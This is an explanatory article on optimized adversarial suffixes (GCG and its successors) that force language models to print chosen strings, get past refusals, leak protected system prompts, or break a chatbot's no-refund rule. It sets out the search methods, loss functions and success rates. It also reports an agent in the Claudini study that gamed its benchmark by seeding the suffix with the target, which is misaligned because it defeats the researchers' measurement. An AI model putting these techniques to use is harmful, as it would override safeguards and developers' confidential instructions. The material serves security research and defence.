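# Optimized suffixes that force arbitrary outputs, and what they show about refusals

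## How a search finds a suffix that steers a language model

An adversarial suffix is text that someone adds to a prompt to make a language model give an output chosen in advance. A search program picks the text piece by piece, and the result usually looks like a jumble of word fragments, brackets and scraps of code. A forced output is one that the model gives because of such a suffix and would almost never give without it. The best-known example is an answer to a harmful request that the model would otherwise refuse.

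The standard search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) as a way to get past refusals. GCG is old for this field but still the point of reference. *Claudini* (2026), a study of automated attack research, calls it the canonical method of its kind and counts more than 30 descendants. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks, begins its history of automated attacks with GCG.

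### Tokens and decoding

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes what is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are mostly common words and fragments of rarer ones, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary size of 201,088 tokens for that pair of openly released models. For each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write text, the program picks one token, adds it to the end, and computes the probabilities again.

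There are two main ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input always yields the same output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. Near zero temperature, sampling is effectively greedy decoding. Chat products mostly sample, because greedy text tends to be dull and repetitive. To force an output under greedy decoding, the wanted token only has to rank first at each position, but under sampling it needs a probability close to 1 for the output to appear reliably.

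A prompt changes the model's output probabilities by changing its context. The weights, which are the numbers set by training, stay the same.

### The chat format and refusals

A chat model is the same kind of program, even though the screen shows a conversation. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the software that runs many open models, explains that the whole exchange reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each message starts and which role it belongs to. The system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, usually comes first. The user's message follows, and then a marker that opens the assistant's reply. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

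Jurafsky and Martin cite a 1,700-word system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that includes a rule against giving out information that could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers also train models to rank the roles. OpenAI's gpt-oss models learned to follow system text over developer text, and developer text over the user's, when instructions conflict. But this ranking is a learned tendency, and the tokens of all the roles enter the same calculation. An attacker normally controls only the user's message and puts the suffix at the end of it, just before the marker that opens the reply.

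Refusals come from training too. Jurafsky and Martin divide training into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to carry out requests, using examples of requests with good responses. In the last stage, alignment, the model learns from pairs of possible replies, with the better one labeled, to produce the better kind. In their example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The preferred reply says that embezzlement is a felony and declines, while the rejected one starts to explain how to fake expense reports. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

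Refusal training has changed since 2023. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used to teach the models behind ChatGPT to either comply in full or refuse, according to the user's apparent intent. That made refusals sensitive to wording even without an optimized suffix. For example, o3 fully answered a technical question about firing a pyrotechnic charge but refused a blunter request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the emphasis from the user's intent to the safety of the output. The training reward multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, and a refusal gets more if it gives a reason and offers an alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports the same shift in a growing body of research on safety training. OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to refuse through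 deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about a written policy before it answers.

All these methods change a model's weights, and so its probabilities. After a harmful request, the tokens that begin a refusal become very likely, and the tokens that begin an answer become very unlikely but not impossible. The function that turns the model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, and a search can try to raise the probability of the tokens that begin an answer.

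### The token-forcing loss

To run such a search, a program needs a number that says how close a given suffix comes to producing the wanted text. The usual choice is the token-forcing loss:

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | context, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the suffix, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the target string, which is the wanted text. The sum runs over all of these tokens. "Context" is the rest of the input, which is the system prompt, the role markers and the user's request. The probability that the model assigns to the i-th target token, given the context, the suffix and the earlier target tokens, is p(tᵢ | …). Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or more. A low loss means that the model assigns the target a high probability.

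Suppose the target has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.25. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. The probability of the whole target is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, or about e^−2.08.

A useful threshold follows. If the loss falls below 0.69, the logarithm of 2, the whole target has a probability above one half. Each of its tokens must then have a probability above one half at its own position, no rival can outrank it, and greedy decoding will print the target word for word. (Greedy decoding may also do so at a higher loss, if the rivals are weak enough.)

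The formula closely resembles the one used to pretrain language models. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, pretraining also minimizes the negative log-probability of the correct next token, and also gives the model the true earlier tokens regardless of what it would have written itself. The difference is that pretraining adjusts the weights to fit a fixed text, while the search keeps the weights fixed and changes the suffix.

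### One step of GCG

A weight can rise by a thousandth, but no token lies a thousandth of the way from "glass" to "under", so the search has to jump from one token to another. It can't try every suffix, because a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss's allows about 10¹⁰⁶ different suffixes of 20 tokens. There are about four million ways to change even a single token in one of them.

GCG narrows the search with gradients. A gradient measures how fast the loss would change if some quantity in the calculation changed slightly. The model represents each token as a long row of zeros with a single 1 at that token's position. GCG computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry in the row, which roughly predicts how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary replaced the current one. This calculation requires access to the model's weights, known as white-box access.

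The forecasts yield a shortlist of replacements for each position in the suffix. The program draws a random batch of candidates from these shortlists, each differing from the current suffix in one token. It runs the model on every candidate to measure its true loss, keeps the one with the lowest loss, then recomputes the gradients and repeats the process. In their main comparisons, Zou and colleagues used 20-token suffixes, shortlists of 256 tokens per position, batches of 512 and 500 steps. Each step tested about a tenth of the 5,120 shortlisted changes, and a whole search evaluated some 256,000 candidates.

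A toy example with invented numbers shows why the search measures the loss as well as predicting it. A user asks for the name of a fruit, the target string is "blue kettle", and the suffix starts as three "maple" tokens. The starting loss is 9.0, so the model would give the target about once in 8,100 attempts. The program shortlists two replacements for each position and draws four of the six to test.

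| Position | Replacement | Loss forecast from the gradient | Loss when the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | glass | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Second | tidy | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Third | under | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Third | glass | 7.4 | 8.8 |

The candidate with the most promising gradient, "tidy" in the second position, raises the loss when tested. The best candidate tested is "under" in the third position, so the suffix becomes "maple maple under", and the target now has a probability of about one in 810. The gradients change with the suffix, and in the next step "tidy" comes up again for the second position. This time, next to "under", it lowers the loss to 4.2. Because the tokens' effects depend on each other, a replacement that raised the loss in one step can lower it in the next. If the loss reaches 0.3 after dozens more steps, the target has a probability of 74%, and greedy decoding prints "blue kettle"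 every time.

The loss can rise for a while before it falls, because the rule that Zou and colleagues published keeps the best candidate in each batch even if it is worse than the current suffix.

### Why the target is usually an agreeable opening

Someone who wants a harmful answer must choose a target string. Zou and colleagues gave two reasons not to use the full text of the answer. A question has many acceptable answers, and the searcher may write down one to which the model gives an especially low probability. A full answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that would work for many.

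They therefore optimized the suffix only for the opening of the reply, an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. They reasoned that a model that has begun to comply will probably continue, because each new token depends on the ones before it. They included the restatement because a search for "Sure" alone might find a suffix that in effect tells the model to forget the question and tell a joke. The reply would then begin with "Sure" but contain nothing harmful.

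Asking a model to begin with "Sure, here's" works much less well than adding an optimized suffix. Zou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 388 harmful requests. It complied with 1.8% of the requests alone, 5.7% when they added that instruction, and 34.3% when they instead added the better of two suffixes optimized on Vicuna, a family of open models.

However, an agreeable opening is an imperfect stand-in for a harmful answer. *AdvPrefix* (2024) found that replies were often incomplete or unfaithful even when the experimenters had written the agreeable opening into the reply themselves. Early ways of counting successes could hide this. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) scored an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of stock phrases, among them "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal". That rule counts a page of nonsense as a success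 but rejects a complete set of instructions if it mentions in passing that the act is illegal. High success rates from that period are therefore better evidence that refusals disappeared than that useful harmful answers replaced them. Targeting the opening is also more complicated with newer models such as gpt-oss, which writes its reasoning in one channel and its final answer in another, so the opening of the answer may not be the first thing it writes.

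The token-forcing loss contains a target string but no term for harm, policy or refusal, so the search runs the same way whether that string begins instructions for building a weapon or a recipe for soup. *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) states the problem in this general form, with some context before the optimized tokens, some context after them, and any target. It also allows other measures of success in place of the token-forcing loss. Its first demonstration made a chat model recite a series of random numbers.

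### From triggers to universal suffixes

The search behind GCG also began outside the study of refusals. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used gradients to find short "triggers" that would push a model towards a chosen prediction on any input. Three words placed in front of film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy in recognising favourable ones from 86.2% to 29.1%, and other triggers made the language model GPT-2 write racist text. Wallace and colleagues considered it impossible to make a strong language model produce one exact text whatever the user had written, so they aimed for text of a similar kind. A year later, in *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the technique to draw out what a model had already learned. Using a prompt found this way, the model RoBERTa sorted favourable from unfavourable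 film reviews with 91% accuracy and no further training. AutoPrompt already used gradients to shortlist replacements and ran the model to test them, as GCG does, but each step considered only one position, while a GCG step considers them all. In the toy case, a step confined to the first position could not have found "under" in the third. Zou and colleagues called the change seemingly minor but found that it had a large effect. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, a single GCG suffix worked on 84% of harmful requests not used in the search, compared with 35% for a single AutoPrompt suffix.

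A universal suffix is one string that works across many different prompts. To find one, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 harmful requests, each with its own agreeable opening as the target, and looked for replacements within the suffix that lowered the total. They added each new request only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, because starting with all 25 gave worse results. They then tested the finished suffix on 100 new requests.

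A suffix transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was optimized on. Transfer matters because the search needs access to a model's weights, but anyone can paste the finished suffix into a chatbot. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tried them on commercial systems of the time. Counting a request as answered if any of their suffixes worked, they reached about 87% on GPT-3.5, roughly half on GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. They suggested that the GPT models were so vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs and so resembled them. As the search went on, the loss on the open models kept falling, but after a certain point the suffixes worked less well on other models, a sign that they had come to depend on quirks of the models they were optimized on.

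Those systems are long out of date, and their success rates don't indicate how well such attacks work on current ones. Two years later, *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) still listed as open questions how well such attacks scale to very large models and how reliable the usual ways of judging success are.

If the same search can find suffixes that force almost any output, then a suffix that overcomes a refusal may be evidence about how inputs steer language models in general, and only weak evidence about which values safety training instilled. The strength of that argument depends on how wide the range of forced outputs is, and on whether suffixes overcome refusals for the same reasons that they force other outputs.

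## Making a model print a chosen string

The easiest way to make a chat model print a chosen sentence is to ask it to repeat the sentence. This requires no search or access to the weights, because instruction tuning teaches models to do what users ask. Developers intend users to have this kind of control over the output.

In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) wanted a test for whether a model has memorized a text, and ran into a problem with one existing definition. It counts a text from the training data as memorized if some prompt makes the model produce it. By that standard, a model that can reliably repeat text from its prompt has memorized its entire training set. The existence of a prompt that produces a string is therefore weak evidence about the model.

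An unreadable suffix does more than a plain request to repeat the string in two cases. In the first, the prompt doesn't contain the output, so a person reading it can't predict the reply and a filter that looks for the string finds nothing. In the second, the model would refuse the plain request, so the search has overcome a trained tendency. Many published suffixes are less clear-cut, because they contain fragments of the target or force text that the model would have repeated if asked.

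Studies also measure success in different ways. Some report the exact-match rate, the strictest common measure, which is the share of attempts in which the output contains the target string word for word. Others give partial credit for overlap or report only the token-forcing loss. A success rate of 80% can therefore mean that four attempts in five produced the whole string, or that the average attempt produced four fifths of it.

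### The numbers test

In their numbers test, Geiping and colleagues picked a 15-digit number and searched for a suffix that would make Llama-2-7B-chat reply with it. They kept a system prompt that Meta later withdrew because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Without the suffix, the model starts its replies with an agreement or a refusal, and the probability that it prints the number is practically zero. With 256 optimized tokens in the prompt, the model printed the number in all 50 sampled replies. The 70B version behaved similarly.

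The suffix didn't have to contain words. One made only of punctuation and symbols also scored 100%, and so did one made of non-Latin tokens. When the search was limited to 94 single characters, the score fell to 31%.

Safety training may not discourage a model from printing digits, so Geiping and colleagues also tested outputs that it does discourage. They used suffixes of only 8 or 16 tokens to make a range of chat models answer with a two-word obscenity. The score, which measures the average overlap between reply and target, was 100% on Llama-2-7B-chat, 90% on InternLM-20B, 43% on Llama-2-13B-chat and 33% on Amber-Safe. A score of 43% therefore doesn't mean that 43% of the replies contained the full obscenity.

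This experiment is close to repetition. Nearly all the suffixes that Geiping and colleagues published contain the insult, a misspelling of it or a near-equivalent in another language, often inside something that looks like a programming command. The models still wrote words they had been trained to avoid, but the suffix usually contained those words or something close to them. The effect could also be brief, as when Llama-2-13B-chat wrote the insult and then declared the conversation a safe and respectful space.

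Suffixes could also make the model print false statements. In one example, Llama-2-7B-chat wrote that the president of the United States is Dwight Schrute, a character in the television comedy *The Office*, and that the capital is in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. With a suffix, the model stated claims of a kind it otherwise corrected, then added details of its own. The score for an attack of this type was 83%.

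Geiping and colleagues then varied the length of the number and the length of the suffix together. Longer numbers needed longer suffixes, and the suffix may have to grow faster than the target. If so, the model's context window limits how much text anyone can dictate, because the suffix has to fit inside it. The results were noisy, though, and a better search would shift them at every length. In their most ambitious attempt, several hundred words of gibberish made the model reproduce the abstract of their own paper, about 150 words long, with an average overlap of 62%.

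### Twenty tokens of gibberish

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, measured how often a search succeeds on 800 target sentences, 200 each from Wikipedia articles, news headlines, corporate emails and a collection of harmful strings. They ran GCG for every sentence on four chat models, the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna and Llama-2. Each search had 1,000 steps to find 20 tokens, which then formed the user's entire message. An attempt counted as successful if the reply contained the whole target under greedy decoding. The searches took about half an hour per sentence on an A100, a data-center graphics processor.

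The harmful strings proved no harder to force than the harmless ones. For the other three sources, the exact-match rates were as follows.

| Source of the target | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 66% | 71% | 40% | 30% |
| News headlines | 40% | 44% | 29% | 13% |
| Corporate emails | 35% | 35% | 20% | 13% |

The search succeeded much more often on shorter targets. For targets of up to 10 tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B. Above 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% on Vicuna-7B and 10% on Llama-2-7B.

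The success rate drops faster with target length than it would if the risk of error per token were constant. A success rate of 71% over ten tokens implies about 97% per token, and at that rate a 22-token target would still succeed 47% of the time. With the prompt length fixed at 20 tokens, each additional target token seems to make the others harder to get right, although the longer targets may also have differed in kind. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly influences the start of the reply, after which the model continues from its own text. In one of their near misses, which fits this explanation, Vicuna-7B correctly wrote that *Moskva* "is the second and final studio album by Russian" and then named the wrong band.

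On Llama-2-7B, lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines.

### Improbable text is harder to force

The surprisal of a text measures how improbable the text is under a model. It has the same formula as the token-forcing loss and is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is a per-token version of surprisal. The suffix has to bring the target's surprisal almost to zero, so a target that starts out more improbable should be harder to force.

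Cherepanova and Zou found some support for this in their four sources, since the models assigned higher probability to the Wikipedia sentences and harmful strings than to the headlines and emails. But four sources is a small sample, and there was no clear trend among individual sentences.

A comparison with the same sentences on two versions of one model is more informative. Other researchers had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books. Cherepanova and Zou tried to force 60 statements about the books on the original and on the altered model. The average surprisal rose from 3.19 to 4.28 nats per token, and the success rate fell from 66% to 36%. (The fine-tuning may have changed other things about the model too.)

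Random strings of tokens were the extreme case, with a surprisal of about 11.6 nats per token on Llama-2-7B. The search succeeded on fewer than 3% of them.

### Gibberish compared with a plain request

Cherepanova and Zou also compared their gibberish with the prompt "Repeat this sentence", followed by the target. On Llama-2-7B, the gibberish made Wikipedia sentences more probable. The loss averaged 0.60 per token, compared with 1.9 for the plain request, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of 55% and 15%. On Vicuna-7B, the plain request worked better, with a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.26 for the gibberish.

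Llama-2 could repeat the sentence correctly and still have a high loss on the plain request. The loss measures how likely the reply is to begin with the target, and Llama-2's chat models often begin with a phrase such as "Sure! Here's". Cherepanova and Zou also describe the gibberish prompts in this comparison as the successful ones, and leaving out the failures would make the method look more effective than it is.

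The gibberish prompts did more than repeat parts of the target. On average, about 2 of a prompt's 20 tokens also occurred in its target, and prompts with more shared tokens were not significantly more successful. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", which none of the targets did, so the search also used what the models had learned about where such sentences appear. But counting shared tokens misses fragments, changed endings and translations. The prompt for "Are these numbers consistent with your expectations" included "these numbers" and "your expectation".

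These prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of those that had worked, changing two or more broke over 90%, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. A plain request to repeat a sentence usually still works with a misspelled word, because many slightly different requests have the same effect. A program that slightly alters incoming text would disable most of the gibberish prompts, so their fragility is useful for defense. It has less bearing on whether a model is controllable, because that depends on whether a working input exists, not on how many similar inputs also work.

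### Ten random tokens in 2026

The failure rate of over 97% for random strings could reflect a limit of the models or a weakness of GCG. *Claudini* helps tell which, because it reports how well better search methods did on this kind of target. The researchers gave AI agents a library of earlier search methods and let them write and test new ones. Each target was 10 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, so a search could not exploit its meaning or style. The prompt contained only the 15-token suffix.

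On Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, a strong older method reached an average loss of 4.02 on targets the agents had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6's best method reached 0.26, and the best by Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, reached 0.24.

The paper defines the loss as a sum over the target's tokens, but these figures must be averages per token. The weakest methods in the comparison scored between 10 and 15 on Llama-2. A model that gave each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.4 per token, or 104 for a ten-token target.

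*Claudini* gives no exact-match rates for random targets, so we can only estimate them from the losses. An average loss of 4.02 per token adds up to 40 for the whole string, a probability of less than one in 10¹⁷. An average of 0.26 adds up to 2.6, a probability of about 7%. Greedy decoding is certain to print the target if the total loss is below 0.69, and 2.6 is still above that. However, the per-token losses varied widely between targets, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Since a loss can't be negative, a few badly missed strings probably raised the average, and the model may well have printed many of the others exactly.

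The gains varied by model. This table gives average losses per token from a separate comparison on five models, in which Claude's best method reached a loss of 0.27 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The middle column shows the best result from any older method, including versions with automatically tuned settings.

| Model | GCG as published | Best older method | Best method written by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
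| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.97 |

Averaged over the five models, the best single older method with its usual settings had a loss of 3.23, and Claude's best methods had 1.85. On Llama-2-7B, Claude's methods brought no gain. GCG with tuned settings did best on that model, and its loss of 3.05 per token still makes a ten-token string extremely unlikely. The newer results therefore don't contradict the low success rate that Cherepanova and Zou found for random strings on the models of 2023, but they do show that the rate doesn't hold for every model.

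Within eight attempts, one agent, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, started the search from a suffix that already contained the target. This was possible because the suffix had 15 tokens and the target only 10. The loss on unseen targets fell to 0.04 per token, lower than any genuine search method achieved on that model. That is 0.4 for a whole string, below the 0.69 threshold. The *Claudini* researchers accepted this as a valid solution to the task as they had set it, but it was no use for studying search methods, so they left it out of the main comparison and told the agent to stop.

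The most reliable way to force a random string was thus a variant of asking the model to repeat it. If a benchmark allows the suffix to be longer than the target, success on it doesn't by itself show whether an attack reveals something new about obscure inputs or only confirms that language models are good at copying.

### The shortest prompt that works

Schwarzschild and colleagues deal with copying by taking the length of the prompt into account. Their adversarial compression ratio compares the length of a string with the length of the shortest prompt that produces it:

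ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

Here y is the string, |y| is its length in tokens, and x* is the shortest prompt for which the model M outputs exactly y under greedy decoding. A prompt that contains the string and an instruction to repeat it is longer than the string, so it gives a ratio of string length to prompt length below 1. If a prompt shorter than the string works, the ratio is above 1, and Schwarzschild and colleagues count the string as memorized. They argue that the information missing from the prompt must then come from the model's weights.

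To estimate the ratio, the program runs GCG with prompts of different lengths, starting with five random tokens. If the search succeeds, the program tries again with one token fewer. If it fails, the program adds five tokens and runs more steps. The search takes between a few minutes and about ten hours per string.

They tested the measure mainly on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data:

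- For 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, the program never found a prompt shorter than the string. (Short prompts are far less numerous than long strings, so most random strings can't have one.)
- The same was true of sentences from Associated Press articles that appeared after the models' training.
- Of a set of famous quotes, Pythia-1.4B had memorized 47%, with an average ratio of 1.17. When ChatGPT had reworded the quotes, the figures fell to 11% and 0.68.
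- Wikipedia sentences from the training data fell between the news sentences and the quotes.

The larger Pythia models had memorized more of the quotes than the smaller ones.

A very short suffix can be enough to make a model print text it has memorized. In a test with Llama-2-7B-chat, adding two optimized tokens after the request "Give me a famous quote" made the model print a particular 16-word quote. When the researchers added a system prompt that forbade famous quotes, the model refused, and those two tokens no longer worked. A new search then found another short suffix that made the model print the quote despite the system prompt.

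The estimated ratio may be too low, because a failed search doesn't prove that no shorter prompt exists. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the tests with a random search in place of GCG and saw the same pattern, so GCG itself is less likely to have caused the differences. A high ratio also doesn't always mean memorization. A model can respond to "count from 1 to 1000" with thousands of tokens because it has learned the rule, without having stored the list.

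In the model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter, nearly as much of the text was compressible as before. Cherepanova and Zou saw a much larger effect, with their success rate falling by almost half. The two groups used different statements and different tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable. In both cases, a search could still find prompts that made the model produce text it no longer gave in reply to ordinary questions.

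### How the results fit together

GCG always succeeded in making Llama-2 print a random number, but almost always failed with random tokens. Much of this difference disappears when the target's surprisal is divided by the number of tokens available to force it. By rough estimates, a digit that could be any of ten has a surprisal of 2.3 nats once the model is writing digits, a token of ordinary text has about 3.2 (the average for the Harry Potter statements), and a random token has 11.6.

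| Target | Estimated surprisal (nats) | Optimized tokens | Nats per optimized token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 digits | 35 | 256 | 0.1 | Every time |
| Sentence of 10 tokens | 32 | 20 | 1.6 | 71% |
| Sentence of 25 tokens | 80 | 20 | 4 | Under 10% |
| 10 random tokens | 116 | 20 | 6 | Under 3% |

The 15-digit number and the short sentence are about equally improbable, but the numbers test used nearly 13 times as many tokens to force its target. Ten random tokens are more than three times as improbable as either. Four rows are too few to establish a general rule, and the experiments differed in other ways, including how they measured success. But the order is what one would expect if each optimized token could raise the target's probability by only a limited amount.

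What a suffix can force a model to print depends on the search method used to find it. On the same Wikipedia sentences and Llama-2 model, the older AutoPrompt method succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 40% for GCG. The best methods in *Claudini* came close to forcing random strings on Qwen-2.5-7B at nearly 8 nats per token, which is higher than any value in the table.

A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model can't be made to print a string. *Claudini* points out that when the suffix is longer than the target, a solution is known to exist, because the suffix can contain the target and tell the model to repeat it. If even the best search misses such a solution on Llama-2-7B, the search is most likely too weak.

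## Making a model leak its instructions, stop, ramble or drop its task

In the numbers test, the searcher knows the wanted output in advance. Someone may instead want a suffix that forces a behaviour, such as making any chatbot recite its hidden instructions. The right output then depends on text the searcher has never seen, so a search for one fixed string can't find such a suffix.

### From a string to a behaviour

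Geiping and colleagues handle this much as a search for a universal suffix does, by minimizing the average loss over many sampled contexts:

L̄(x) = (1/N) Σₖ L(x; cₖ, tₖ)

Here cₖ is one of N sampled contexts, tₖ is the target for that context, and L is the token-forcing loss of the suffix x. A context might be a system prompt or a user's question with its role markers.

The targets determine the behaviour. If every target is the same sentence, the search looks for a suffix that makes the model answer everything with that sentence. If every target is the special token that ends a reply, it looks for a suffix that makes the model say nothing. If each target is a copy of its own context, the objective contains no fixed text, and the search looks for a suffix that makes the model repeat whatever came before.

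GCG works as before, except that each step measures the loss on a batch of 8 to 32 contexts. The finished suffix then has to work on contexts not used in the search, since otherwise it may only fit the examples it was optimized on.

The target doesn't have to be text either. In one experiment, Geiping and colleagues looked for tokens that would affect the model's output probabilities in the same way as the name "Sam Altman", while barring the search from using the name itself. Llama-2-13B-chat then responded to a request for a joke about this gibberish with a joke about the head of OpenAI. (They used the 13B model because the 7B version refused to tell jokes.)

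Searching for a suffix that causes a behaviour requires a numerical measure of that behaviour, and a poor measure leads to the wrong behaviour. When Geiping and colleagues searched for suffixes that made a list of stock refusals as improbable as possible, Llama-2 still refused, but in mock-Shakespearean English. One reply began with "Verily" and declared the request impossible. The loss was low despite the refusals because none of the listed phrases had become likely.

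### Reciting the system prompt

Many developers keep their system prompts secret because a competitor could use them to copy much of the product. In *PLeak*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that 55% of the 7,165 applications they counted on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots, had confidential prompts.

Geiping and colleagues searched for a suffix that would make a model repeat its system prompt, using a public collection of prompts as the contexts. To make the task harder, they added an instruction never to reveal the prompt under any circumstances. One of the resulting suffixes scored 90.4% on Llama-2-7B-chat with system prompts that the search had not used. (As in the numbers test, the score is an average overlap.)

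Suffixes were less effective on other models. On a second collection of system prompts, suffixes for Llama-2-13B-chat scored 62% and those for Vicuna-13B scored 40%. Comparable suffixes for the 7B Llama model scored 69% and 73% on that collection, so the difference between the two Llama models is smaller than a comparison with 90.4% would suggest. The 7B model's score also fell, to 54.7%, when the suffix had to make it both repeat its instructions and write a command to email them to the attacker.

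Suffixes without any letters worked at least as well as ordinary ones. One made of punctuation and symbols scored 80% on the 7B model. Such a suffix can work because the system prompt is already in the context, and the suffix only has to make the model copy it. To force a random number, the suffix must determine every digit. This helps explain why one fixed suffix can produce long texts that its finder has never seen, even though forcing a chosen text of the same length is very hard.

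All of these results required white-box access to the model under attack, but PLeak did not. In PLeak, Hui and colleagues ran their search on a stand-in model with made-up system prompts, then sent the finished queries to real applications. Their loss was nearly the same as that of Geiping and colleagues, with each prompt's contribution divided by its length. The search first targeted the opening tokens of each prompt and gradually extended the target to the whole text, because a model that has begun to recite a text tends to continue. They also sent several queries to each application and kept what the replies had in common.

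They recovered the exact system prompts of 68% of 50 applications on Poe. Queries written by hand recovered 20%, and optimized attacks adapted from work on refusals recovered 18%. The last result suggests that the objective mattered more than the use of an optimizer.

*Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning* (Wang and Qi, 2025) later improved the loss by giving more weight to the target tokens to which the model still assigned the lowest probability. On 34 system prompts not used in the search, the average share of tokens recovered rose from 0.85 to 0.92.

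However, overlap scores can mislead. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarize the coming meetings. A version that tells the agent to refuse these tasks scores 84 out of 100 on a common measure of overlap, while an accurate paraphrase scores 27. High overlap is still good evidence that a model copied its prompt, but a low score doesn't show that the prompt stayed secret.

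System prompts have also become harder to extract in full. Li and colleagues tested an existing attack on 150 prompts, from simple role descriptions of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. It recovered less of the longer, more structured prompts, and less still when the user could see only the final answer, not the model's reasoning or tool calls. Their own method, which needs no access to weights, rewrites its queries based on what each reply reveals. It recovered more than earlier attacks did from GPT-4o and from six agents that operate phones, websites and computers.

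### Leaks without gibberish

An attacker can often obtain a system prompt without an optimizer. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to show its system prompt so that they could compare it with those of its subagents. It printed all 6,973 tokens. They then built an agent that chose among 28 ways of asking, and reported success on all 41 commercial models they tried.

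Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if different questions drew similar descriptions from a model, whether or not those descriptions matched the real prompt. A model could pass by inventing the same plausible instructions each time, and about a quarter of the models named the wrong company as their developer. The researchers did compare one recovered prompt, Claude Code's, with the original in its published software, and found the same content in different words. In a separate test with known prompts, an instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the recovered text by only 6%, while a warning that described the types of attack reduced it by 18.4%.

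*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) used a stricter test. The researchers put a random 16-character code in the system prompt, told the model to protect it, and counted a success only if the exact code appeared in a reply. An AI agent, directed by a researcher and without access to the models' weights, obtained the code from 296 of 363 models available in October 2026. Of the rest, 50 did not reveal the code and 17 were unreachable or unsuitable for the test.

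Most of the successful requests were simple. The first technique, asking for a French translation of the instructions, worked on 116 models. Asking for a rewrite in simpler English, with the code unchanged, worked on another 67. The models that kept the code secret included Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Newer models didn't always do better than older ones. GPT-5 kept the code secret, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed it.

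Serpa and colleagues stress that a model that kept the code secret had resisted only the techniques they tried, and might still reveal it when given a suffix found by white-box search. They also distinguish revealing the code from producing harmful content. The code was meaningless, and printing it was wrong only because the system prompt had forbidden it.

### A refund against the rules

A system prompt can forbid other things besides disclosure. Geiping and colleagues invented a chatbot for a car dealership in Ohio. Its instructions stated that all sales were final, that its answers were legally binding, and that it must not give refunds, whatever the complaint. A user then asked for a refund on a $100,000 Honda Civic. With 64 optimized tokens added after the request, Llama-2-7B-chat offered a full refund and asked for the customer's bank details, and the attack scored 100%.

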